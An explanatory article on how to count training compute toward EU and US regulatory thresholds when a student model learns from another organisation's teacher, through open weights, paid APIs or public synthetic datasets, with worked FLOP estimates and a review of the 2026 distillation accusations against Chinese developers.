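# Counting training compute when the teacher model belongs to another organisation

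## What is counted, and what the student's developer can see

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used compute thresholds to pick out models for extra scrutiny. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law presumes a model to be powerful or places duties on its developer.

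Training compute is fairly simple to count when a developer trains a model on its own machines and on text that people wrote. It is harder to count in distillation, where the model (the student) learns from the outputs of another model (the teacher), because some of the computation behind the student took place in the teacher's training run. If another organisation owns the teacher, the student's developer may not know how much compute that run used, or even how large the teacher is.

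### Why laws count compute

A regulator cannot test a model for danger before it exists, but the developer can estimate its training compute in advance, because it books the chips and chooses the data before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) bases much of its case for thresholds on this. Compute also roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found scaling laws, which describe how a model's error at predicting text falls as its training compute rises. An outsider can in principle check the compute figure, since a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without seeing the model. And because chips are expensive, most small developers stay below a threshold.

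Heim and Koessler want compute to be used only as a first filter. In their scheme, exceeding the compute threshold triggers notification and testing, and the test results then help decide which safeguards the model needs.

Some of these advantages are weaker in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them. Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to capability, as Epoch AI, a research institute, argues in a newsletter post written with Google DeepMind's policy writers. When legislators drafted the EU AI Act, pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) took 90–99% of all training compute. Developers have since shifted work into other methods, and a sum of the student's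 own training stages leaves out what the teacher contributed. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe a possible way around the law, in which a developer uses a teacher to build a model that stays under a threshold it would otherwise have crossed. How much ability the student gains from the teacher is an empirical question.

Three thresholds matter for what follows.

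- **10^23 FLOP:** according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, training compute above this level helps to identify a "general-purpose" model, provided that the model can generate language, or images or video from text.
- **10^25 FLOP:** above this level the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities and poses systemic risk, which brings duties of notification, evaluation and incident reporting that the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes as undelayed by that July's amendment.
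- **10^26 FLOP:** above this level US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, now defunct, required developers to report to the government.

### Estimating the FLOP

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token the model runs a forward pass. In that pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters spends about 2N FLOP per token. The cost is about the same whether the model is reading a token of a prompt or writing a token of an answer. Over D tokens:

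**Writing or reading text: C ≈ 2 × N × D**

Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter so that the model's next prediction is better. It costs about twice as much as the forward pass, since each parameter now takes part in two such multiply-and-add steps: one carries the error signal back to earlier layers, and the other computes the parameter's own correction. That makes 4N, and with the forward pass 6N:

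**Training: C ≈ 6 × N × D**

N includes only the active parameters. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network for each token, and the idle part adds no compute.

Both formulas leave out some operations, mainly those of the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others in a text and needs more compute as texts get longer. The omission seldom matters much. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, checked the training formula against Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. The study also gives an example that uses both formulas. In a late stage of its training, Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI, learned from 150 million tokens while a frozen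 reference model only processed them. The learning takes 6ND and the processing 2ND, so the total is 8 × 405 billion × 150 million, or about 5 × 10^20 FLOP.

A second method starts from the machines and ignores the model's design:

**Hardware estimate: C = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed in FLOP per second × utilisation**

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. The guidelines of the European Commission (2025) on general-purpose models include the example of an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, this comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

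Utilisation is the weakest part of the estimate. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, so someone who knows every other input can still only narrow the compute to a threefold range. For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. To perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, that cluster would need about 136 days at 20% utilisation, 68 days at 40% and 45 days at 60%.

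Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to try both, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That is close enough to tell 10^23 from 10^25, but less adequate for a model near a threshold, given that the Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%.

A chip log records everything that ran on the chips but doesn't show which technique each operation served, while the parameter formulas can be used to estimate the compute used in each step. A developer also has no log for chips in somebody else's data centre, where an outside teacher (one that another organisation owns) usually runs.

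### Three amounts behind one student

In its discussion of distillation, Epoch AI separates the student's training, the teacher's training and the teacher's work in producing the outputs. The same split serves for any student:

- **Own compute** is the FLOP spent on updating the student's parameters. If the student starts from the weights (the stored parameters) of an existing base model, the FLOP behind those weights belong here too.
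- **Generation compute** is the FLOP that the teacher spends on producing the outputs from which the student learns.
- **The teacher's training compute** is the FLOP spent on training the teacher before it produced those outputs.

EU guidance treats the three differently, and leaves the last one out.

An example with an open teacher shows the amounts of compute involved. Suppose a developer trains a student with 1.54 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens of ordinary text, the same figures as one of the small language models in the Commission's annex. The developer then downloads Llama 3.1 405B, has it write 10 billion tokens of explanations and worked solutions, and trains the student on them once. Llama's training total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. The calculation ignores the prompts, which would add 2N FLOP per token.

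| Part | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Own compute | 6 × 1.54 billion × 18.01 trillion | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| Generation compute | 2 × 405 billion × 10 billion | 8.1 × 10^21 |
| Teacher's training compute | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

The student's own compute is about 60 times below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Adding the generation compute raises the total by 5%, which leaves it far below the threshold. Adding the teacher's training compute multiplies the total by about 230 and puts the student at nearly four times the threshold. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the attribution rule, which determines how much of the teacher's compute is added to the student's total. No plausible error in the formulas would change the total nearly as much.

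Generation compute will not always be the smallest of the three. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter of the teacher, while training on it takes 6 FLOP per parameter of the student, so generation takes more compute per token whenever the teacher is more than three times the student's size. Here the teacher is 263 times as large, and each token takes 88 times as much compute to generate as to train on. At that rate, generation compute equals own compute at about 205 billion generated tokens. If Llama had generated all 18 trillion tokens of the student's training data, generation would have taken about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU threshold.

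Compute used to generate text that is later discarded also counts. The Commission gives the case of a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10. In the example above, the same selection would raise generation compute tenfold, to about half of the student's own compute. At least one real case is of this order. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for phi-4, which the stronger model GPT-4o helped to produce, took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pre-training, and calls phi-4 a relatively extreme example.

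The teacher's training compute, by contrast, is the same whether the student learns from ten thousand tokens or ten trillion. Meta used its 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP once, so if a thousand developers each add that figure to their own totals, they count the same operations a thousand times.

### Who has the figures

The example works only because Meta published what the formulas need. Developers often distil from their own teacher. Meta, for instance, trained the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models with the help of a larger one, Behemoth, and could look up all three amounts in its own records. Developers who use another organisation's teacher see less, and how much less depends on how they access it. Some download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy. Others send prompts through an API, which returns answers while the model stays on its owner's servers. Others only download a dataset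 that the teacher wrote.

| What the student's developer needs to know | In-house teacher | Open-weight teacher | Teacher behind an API | Teacher known only through a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's active parameters | Yes | Yes, from the published files | Only if the owner publishes them | Only if the dataset names the teacher and its size is public |
| Tokens the teacher read and wrote for the student | Yes | Yes, if the developer ran the teacher itself | Yes, for text it sent and received | Published text only; rarely the rejected drafts |
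| Hardware and time for generation | Yes | Yes, if the developer ran the teacher itself | No | Only if the dataset's maker reports them |
| Tokens in the teacher's training | Yes | Only if the owner publishes them | Only if the owner publishes them | Only if the teacher has a name and its owner publishes them |
| Hardware and time for the teacher's training | Yes | Only if the owner publishes them | Only if the owner publishes them | Only if the teacher has a name and its owner publishes them |
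| Teacher's training history, including its own teachers | Yes, unless it had an outside teacher | Only if the owner publishes it | Only if the owner publishes it | Only if the teacher has a name and its owner publishes it |

Downloading an open-weight model gives its exact parameter count, and with it a good figure for generation compute, but the number of training tokens can't be worked out from the weights. The user of an open-weight model therefore depends on disclosure for the teacher's training compute, just as an API customer does, and Erben and colleagues say it is unusual for developers to report training compute. The same problem can affect own compute. A developer who builds on another organisation's base model has to include the FLOP used to train it, and may have no source for that figure except the other organisation.

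With an API, the developer doesn't know the teacher's parameter count either. It knows how many tokens it bought, so it has D for the generation formula but not N, and it can't use the hardware formula because the chips belong to the API's owner. If the developer has only a dataset, it may not even know which model was the teacher. Erben and colleagues doubt that an auditor could easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone guess which model wrote it.

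### Text and probabilities

How the developer accesses the teacher also determines what kind of output the student can learn from. To write each token, a model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. It then picks one token, and only that token appears in the text. If the teacher gives "sofa" a probability of 70% and "couch" 25%, the rest is spread thinly over thousands of other tokens. When the teacher picks "sofa", a student trained on the text gets only that word, while training on the probabilities also teaches it that "couch" was a good second choice and that nearly everything else was wrong.

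In training, the difference lies in the loss, the quantity that the student's training tries to make small. Write p(v) for the probability that the teacher gives to token v, and q(v) for the student's. Then:

- learning from text: loss = −log q(t), where t is the token that the teacher wrote;
- learning from probabilities: loss = −Σ p(v) log q(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

Learning from logits requires the teacher's full list of probabilities p(v) at each position. The teacher and student must also share a vocabulary, or the developer needs a way to translate between the two vocabularies. An in-house or open-weight teacher can supply the full list, but most APIs don't, and a public dataset normally contains only text. Epoch AI uses "distillation" only for learning from logits, though many writers also use it for training on the teacher's text.

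The teacher uses about 2ND of compute whether it supplies probabilities or text, because one forward pass yields both the probabilities and the token. Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommend counting the teacher's FLOP when it supplies probabilities, which they see as a signal made for one particular student, but not when it writes text, which other models could reuse. But probabilities can also be reused. If a frozen teacher computes them over a fixed set of documents, they do not depend on the student, and a second student with the same vocabulary could use them. The study lists the attribution of distillation among its open problems.

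When the teacher is an outside model behind an API, the student's developer gets text, which mostly settles the distinction. The developer can learn little from that text about the compute used to generate it. A model with 405 billion parameters uses about 50 times as much compute as one with 8 billion to write the same sentence, and the developer can't tell from the sentence which model wrote it.

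## Learning from a competitor's model through its API

A developer that buys answers from a competitor's model has records of every prompt it sent and every answer it received, including those it later discarded, and an invoice listing the tokens and the price. It has almost no information about the competitor's side of the purchase, which the competitor has commercial reasons to keep private.

How much this ignorance matters depends on what the law requires to be counted. Even if the customer has to guess the teacher's size, its records are enough to show that generation compute is usually small compared with the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The records don't help the customer estimate the teacher's training compute.

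### What the customer knows

The most useful entry on the invoice is the token count, which is D in the generation formula. It is often a better source for D than the customer's stored text, because many recent models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. Providers commonly bill for all of that reasoning but show the customer only a summary, or nothing. A developer who counted only the visible text would then miss much of the compute the teacher used.

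The billed token count can also overstate the compute used. In a long conversation, the customer resends the earlier turns with each new prompt and is billed for them again. Many providers store and reuse the results of processing those turns, usually charging less for them, so the repeated tokens take little new compute. If the invoice lists these tokens separately, the customer can leave them out of the count.

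The formula underestimates compute for very long texts because it omits most of the attention mechanism. Erben and colleagues advise using a more detailed formula when training consists mainly of texts above roughly 100,000 tokens, and the same reasoning applies to a teacher that reads or writes such texts. But the detailed formula requires the teacher's internal dimensions, which an API customer doesn't know.

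To estimate the parameter count N, the customer has only the model's product name. The provider can change the model behind that name, or send easy questions to a smaller model, without telling the customer.

The hardware formula doesn't avoid this problem. Erben and colleagues give closed models behind an API as the main case of "inaccessible hardware". They add that what developers can measure in practice limits what a definition of cumulative training compute can sensibly include.

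### The accusations of 2026

The best public figures on how much text developers take from competitors come from companies that accuse others of doing it.

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee that deals with competition with China. According to Bloomberg's account in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models through distillation. According to a Reuters report in The News, OpenAI also said in the memo that DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain outputs for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

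Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days later, attributes exchanges with Claude models to three Chinese developers: over 150,000 to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. The post doesn't define an exchange, but the natural reading is one prompt with its answer. In written testimony to the House committee, Yusuf Mahmood says that Google and xAI have made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

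Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for distillation. By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in fourteen days of July, and over 3.4 million to Zhipu (Z.ai) in June and July. These add up to about 190 million, more than eleven times February's total. Anthropic also named Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax.

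The US government has made the same accusation in vaguer terms. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that a joint advisory by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accuses six named Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" since 2024. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation on a wide scale.

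The Chinese Embassy in Washington rejected the accusations in the spring and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights," according to TechRadar. China has since threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses the allegations to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to the Reuters report in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

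Others dispute that distillation is unusual. In June, after an earlier letter from Anthropic about Alibaba, Tian Feng told the Chinese newspaper Global Times that distillation is a widely used technique and that the accusation was an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

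Distilling competitors' models seems to be common. According to *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), Elon Musk testified in court this year that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to one another. Tom's Hardware also repeats a claim in the South China Morning Post that the American company Thinking Machines used several other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its model Inkling.

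Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's counts. The company competes with the developers it accuses. It also supports export controls on chips, and said in its February post that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much China's AI sector as a whole relies on distillation. For estimating compute, though, the counts only need to be accurate to within a factor of about ten.

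### An estimate from tokens

Anthropic's February figures add up to 16.55 million exchanges. The post doesn't give the number of tokens per exchange or the size of the Claude models, so an outsider has to assume both. Suppose that an average exchange has 2,000 tokens, counting prompt and answer together, and that the teacher has 100 billion active parameters. Then:

**16.55 million exchanges × 2,000 tokens × 2 × 100 billion parameters ≈ 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP**

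This is less than 0.1% of the EU's threshold, and it covers three developers together.

Both assumptions could be badly wrong. A coding session can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and the teacher might be several times larger than Llama 3.1 405B. With 20,000 tokens per exchange and a trillion active parameters, the estimate rises a hundredfold to 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6.6% of the threshold. With 200 tokens and 10 billion parameters, it falls a hundredfold to 6.6 × 10^19. The same calculation for each developer gives:

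| Developer | Anthropic's report | Exchanges | FLOP at 2,000 tokens and 100 billion parameters | FLOP at 20,000 tokens and 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | 150,000 | 6.0 × 10^19 | 6.0 × 10^21 |
| Moonshot | February | 3.4 million | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| MiniMax | February | 13 million | 5.2 × 10^21 | 5.2 × 10^23 |
| Alibaba | September | 151 million | 6.0 × 10^22 | 6.0 × 10^24 |
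| Moonshot | September | 23 million | 9.2 × 10^21 | 9.2 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek | September | 12.1 million | 4.8 × 10^21 | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Zhipu | September | 3.4 million | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^23 |

Only Alibaba's figure comes near 10^25 FLOP, and only under the high assumptions. Even then, adding all of it to one student would be a mistake. According to Infobae, Anthropic says Alibaba used the material for three generations of its Qwen models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) and the campaign targeted two versions of Claude. A developer that buys one batch of text and trains three students on it must decide whether to count the whole batch or a third of it towards each student's total, which could change a student's generation compute threefold.

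The US agencies' figure of "billions of tokens" is a rough check on the 2,000 tokens per exchange. Anthropic's two sets of counts total about 206 million exchanges by five developers, all of whom are among the six in the advisory. If the agencies meant fewer than ten billion tokens, an exchange would average under 50 tokens, or two or three sentences. That is implausibly short for campaigns aimed at coding and step-by-step reasoning, so the agencies were probably speaking loosely or counted only part of the traffic. If they meant the figure literally, the compute would be even lower.

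Some of the exchanges probably didn't produce training text. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to build its training infrastructure and to help with research on model design. When an engineer asks a competitor's model to fix software, the answer isn't used to train a student model, so the compute that produced it isn't generation compute.

Grading is a harder case, in which the teacher scores the student's answers and the student learns from the scores. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude this way. Grading is also an ordinary technique in open research. Erben and colleagues describe the recipe for Tülu 405B, in which a strong model such as GPT-4o rates the answers of other models. A grader may read a thousand tokens and write only a number, so almost all of the compute goes into processing the prompt. A developer who counted only the teacher's output would miss that compute.

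### An estimate from spending

The token estimate requires a guess at the teacher's size, but a second method avoids that guess by starting from the API bill. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that developers who query a closed system should be allowed, and often expected, to make a reasonable estimate from what they know about the system and the market value of compute. They compare this to financial accounting, where companies report a "fair value" for assets that have no exact price.

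The market value of compute is the price of chip time. This section assumes that a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and achieves 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40% of the peak speed of an H100. The assumed speed is in the middle of the range that Erben and colleagues give for training.

**4 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds ÷ $2 ≈ 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar**

At this rate 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, and 10^23 FLOP about $140,000. A developer who spent $1 million on a competitor's API therefore bought at most 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP of generation compute, about 7% of the EU's threshold, however large the teacher is.

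The spending method gives an upper limit on compute as long as the provider charges at least what its chip time costs. It normally has to charge much more, because the price also covers staff, idle chips, research and profit. Under the assumptions of the token estimate, one exchange takes 4 × 10^14 FLOP, or one second on one chip. All 16.55 million exchanges in Anthropic's February post would then need about 4,600 chip-hours, worth about $9,200. If the provider charged $10 per million tokens (a round number for illustration), the customers would pay about $331,000. The spending method would convert this bill to 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 36 times the token estimate.

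A customer who has both the bill and the token count can get something more useful out of them, namely an upper bound on the teacher's size. Each token takes 2N FLOP, and the provider can't spend more on it than the customer paid, so:

**N ≤ price per token × 7.2 × 10^17 ÷ 2**

A price of $10 per million tokens allows up to 3.6 trillion active parameters, which rules out very little. A price of $1 per million allows up to 360 billion. Providers usually charge less for tokens that the model reads than for tokens it writes, although both take about 2N FLOP, so the price of input normally gives the tighter bound. (It fails if the provider sells input at a loss and makes up the difference on output.)

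The bound also depends on what the provider pays for compute. A provider with newer chips or its own data centres may get more FLOP per dollar than a customer who rents by the hour. The number format matters too. Erben and colleagues note that halving the number of bits typically doubles the operations a chip can perform per second, and providers often run finished models in formats with fewer bits. If the provider gets four times as many FLOP per dollar as assumed here, $3.5 million buys 10^25 FLOP. On the other hand, chips usually achieve a smaller share of their peak speed when generating text than in training. To get an upper bound, a cautious regulator would have to assume the lowest plausible cost of compute.

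Subsidies are a more serious problem. AI companies give away credits, and they sell flat-rate monthly subscriptions to people who may use far more than the fee covers. If a customer pays a tenth of what its chip time costs, the spending estimate can come out ten times too low. The customer can partly correct for this by multiplying its tokens by the provider's list price instead of using what it paid. That doesn't help if the list price is below cost, as it may be when a company is trying to gain market share.

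The method fails when access is unpaid, because a bill of zero gives an estimate of zero. It also fits the campaigns in Anthropic's reports poorly, because Anthropic calls the accounts behind them fraudulent and outsiders don't know what the account holders paid. Tom's Hardware reports that some developers also buy logs of other customers' conversations with a model. The price of those logs has no fixed relation to the teacher's compute.

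Casper and colleagues are more confident about the bill than this suggests. They call the cost of purchased queries "unambiguous and auditable", and partly for that reason they want laws to have a separate spending threshold, which could cover a developer even when its compute is uncertain. That works for a company with proper accounts that pays the normal price. They would also require developers to justify each estimate in an itemised report, and suggest that regulators publish accepted methods and margins of error. A standard cost per FLOP would be an obvious addition, since otherwise each developer could choose the figure that suits it.

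### When the teacher's size matters

The hundredfold ranges above reflect an outsider's uncertainty. The developer can make a narrower estimate because it knows how many tokens it bought and only has to guess N.

Suppose a student's own compute is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and its developer bought as much text as Anthropic attributes to MiniMax in February. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, that is 26 billion tokens. If the teacher has 10 billion active parameters, generation compute is 5.2 × 10^20 FLOP. If it has a trillion, the figure is 5.2 × 10^22, which is still under 2% of the student's own compute and well within the 30% error the European Commission accepts. The developer could assume a trillion parameters and report the result. Erben and colleagues would go further and let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together account for less than 20% of total compute.

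For most students near the EU's main threshold of 10^25 FLOP, not knowing the teacher's size makes little difference as long as only generation compute counts. Alibaba's volume of exchanges could be an exception if the exchanges were long and the teacher very large. The teacher's size could also matter at the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps to identify general-purpose models. With the same 26 billion tokens, a student trained with 7 × 10^22 FLOP of its own compute would stay below the lower threshold if the teacher had 100 billion active parameters, but cross it if the teacher had a trillion.

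If the teacher's training compute also counts, the developer of the first student can't tell which side of the threshold it is on. A teacher trained with 10^24 FLOP would bring the total to 4 × 10^24, well below the threshold of 10^25. A teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP would bring it to more than ten times the threshold. The customer's records don't show which case applies. The token count doesn't help, because under a rule that adds all of the teacher's training compute, a single exchange with a teacher above 10^25 FLOP would put any student over the threshold.

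The customer can't estimate the teacher's training compute from its API bill either. The spending method works for generation because the customer pays for the chip time used to generate its outputs. Some of the price also goes towards recovering the cost of the training run, but the customer doesn't know how much, or how many other customers share that cost.

Casper and colleagues don't make clear whether they would count a competitor's training run. They want to close what they call the distillation loophole, in which a developer omits the compute used to train the teacher. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the training of R1, a model from which V3 partly learned, but DeepSeek trained both models. Their general principle covers the compute "that the developer expends", along with its purchases and partnerships, and exempts open resources that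 the developer gets for free. A paid API isn't free or open, so the exemption doesn't apply, but the customer has bought answers rather than a training run. On a narrow reading, only the compute used to generate those answers counts, and reasonable estimates of it are available. On a broad reading, the competitor's training run counts too, and the customer can't estimate it from the market value of compute.

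### Why customers may not report truthfully

The calculations so far assume that the developer wants to report the right figure. A developer that learned from a competitor's model may not, because AI companies commonly forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. Anthropic says that the campaigns it reported in February violated its terms of service, and Mahmood says the same of the campaigns that Google and xAI complained about. Sokhansanj agrees that distillation often breaches providers' terms.

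An ordinary paying customer faces limited legal risk. Sokhansanj argues that copyright, patent and trade secret law all fit distillation poorly, and that since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaching a provider's terms generally isn't enough for liability under the main US law against computer fraud. But using a false identity, or trying to get back in after a provider has cut off access, could bring civil claims or even criminal charges.

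But a developer has other reasons to keep quiet. The provider can close its account, which hurts if the developer also depends on the model for daily work, or publicly accuse it, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with other developers. Chinese developers also risk sanctions, which a bill before Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would authorise. If a compute report naming the teacher and the number of tokens became public, it would give the teacher's owner a written admission.

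Developers have the most reason to hide API purchases when the omission would greatly reduce their reported compute. If a law counts only generation compute, leaving out the purchases usually changes a developer's total by a few per cent at most, so the regulator loses little and a developer near the threshold gains little by lying. If the law counts the teacher's training compute, a developer that reports its purchases admits to a breach of contract and may push its student over the threshold, which brings further duties. It can avoid both by describing the text as its own. An auditor would struggle to disprove that claim from the dataset alone, though the provider's logs might reveal the purchases.

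Developers would be less afraid to report if their reports were confidential or required less detail. A developer can work out an upper bound on generation compute from its total spending on outside APIs, priced at list rates, without naming the models it used. However, reporting the teacher's training compute would identify the teacher.

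## Training on public datasets written by other people's models

A developer can train a model on an outside teacher's answers without sending the teacher a prompt. Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data, has millions of answers that other people obtained from teachers and released for free. A developer who downloads them has no invoice or logs, only the text and whatever its publisher wrote about it.

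A public dataset can still come with more information about its teacher than an API customer gets. Publishers often use an open-weight teacher and name it, so outsiders can estimate the compute used to generate the data. Deciding whose total should include that compute is harder, because any number of developers can train on the same dataset.

### How publishers make and pass on a dataset

OpenThoughts3-1.2M is a collection of 1.2 million worked answers to questions in mathematics, programming and science. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) describe how they made it. They took questions from existing collections, used models to select the harder ones, and removed duplicates from the maths and science questions. The teacher, QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, then answered each remaining question 16 times. The 1.2 million answers therefore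 cover about 75,000 questions.

The team kept all of QwQ's answers after finding that none of the filters it tested worked significantly better than training on everything. It did filter the questions, and only some 53,000 of about 3 million maths questions ended up in the dataset. To choose them, the team had GPT-4.1-mini, a closed OpenAI model, answer the questions and kept those with the longest answers. No student trains on GPT-4.1-mini's answers, but generating them still took compute.

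The team filtered an earlier release, OpenThoughts-114K, differently, removing maths and programming answers that failed automatic checks. Its teacher was DeepSeek-R1. According to Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B*, the project trained one student on this dataset and another on an unverified version. If both versions came from the same generation run, and rejected answers are counted, the two students have the same generation compute even though one was not trained on them.

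Publishers also reuse one another's data. For OpenThoughts2-1M, the Open Thoughts team took 600,000 checked examples from another public dataset, OpenR1-Math. For OpenThoughts3, it took maths questions that a model had written for an earlier collection. If that model was itself another model's student, the result is a chain of teachers, which the next section covers. Other people then copy the finished dataset. Its description, Open Thoughts' *OpenThoughts3 1.2M*, also appears on Hugging Face under another account, and the site HyperAI hosts its own copy of the files.

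Information about the teacher can be lost each time a dataset is re-released. A dataset called *qwen 9b 3m* reuses prompts from a mixture that AllenAI assembled for its Tülu 3 models. Its rows record where each prompt came from, the generation settings and what appears to be the length of the answer in tokens (11,492 in one row). The dataset's name suggests that the teacher was a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. Copying the rows into a larger mixture under a new name would remove that clue.

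### Calculating the generation compute

Anyone who has the OpenThoughts3 files can count the tokens in them. Suppose, in round figures, that the answers average 10,000 tokens each, or 12 billion in total, and that GPT-4.1-mini processed 1,000 tokens for each of the 3 million maths questions. The student, OpenThinker3-7B, is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on the answers for five epochs. The last row of the table assumes that the base model was trained on 18 trillion tokens, as in the first section's example.

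| Part | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B writes the answers | 2 × 32 billion × 12 billion | 7.7 × 10^20 |
| GPT-4.1-mini helps to select maths questions | 2 × unknown size × 3 billion | 6 × 10^19 at 10 billion parameters, 6 × 10^20 at 100 billion |
| The student trains on the answers | 6 × 7 billion × 60 billion | 2.5 × 10^21 |
| Earlier training of the base model | 6 × 7 billion × 18 trillion | 7.6 × 10^23 |

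The size of GPT-4.1-mini is missing. Including this model could nearly double the generation compute, but the two models together would still add less than 0.2% to the student's total.

Guha and colleagues also report that generating the answers took 22,000 H100 chip-hours. At the 20–60% utilisation that is usual in training, that would amount to between 1.6 × 10^22 and 4.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 20 to 60 times the token estimate. The chips probably ran far below those rates. If the answers average 10,000 tokens, each chip generated only about 150 tokens per second and achieved about 1% of its peak speed. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip spends much of that time fetching parameters from memory. Longer answers would reduce the gap but not eliminate it, since even 30,000 tokens per answer implies a utilisation of only 3%. A publisher that reports chip hours for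 generation therefore needs to report measured utilisation as well. Without it, the token count is a safer basis for estimating compute.

Neither method covers the experiments behind the recipe. The team ran more than 1,000, each with 31,600 examples. If every experiment had needed fresh answers, the team would have generated about 32 million, 26 times as many as it published, though some experiments probably reused answers. The project's Hugging Face organisation holds over 5,000 datasets, according to an account of a conference talk (AI Engineer, 2025). The European Commission lets developers leave out failed experiments in data generation, so most of this work would not count even if the dataset were private.

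Outsiders can't do the calculation for some datasets. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers for teaching a model which replies people prefer. Its makers used 17 different models, many of them closed, and the owners of the closed ones have disclosed neither their training compute nor their parameter counts. This matters little for a collection of modest size. Generating a million answers of 1,000 tokens each with a model that has a trillion active parameters would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.02% of the EU's threshold of 10^25.

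Publishers can also generate text on the scale of pre-training. Generating a trillion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B would take 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 8% of the threshold. If the publisher kept only one draft in a hundred to get those trillion tokens, generation would take 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or eight times the threshold. At that scale, the number of rejected drafts matters more than anything else on the dataset's card, because people who download the dataset see only the drafts that were kept.

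### One dataset, a thousand students

Suppose the publisher kept everything it generated, so the trillion-token dataset took 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP to generate, and a thousand developers each train a student on it. An attribution rule could add the full amount to every student's total, divide it equally among the students, or add nothing. The last column of the table shows the effect of each rule on a student whose own compute is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

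| Rule | Added to each student | Added to all 1,000 students | Total for a student with 9.5 × 10^24 of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full amount | 8.1 × 10^23 | 8.1 × 10^26 | 1.03 × 10^25, above the threshold |
| Equal share | 8.1 × 10^20 | 8.1 × 10^23 | 9.501 × 10^24, below it |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 9.5 × 10^24, below it |

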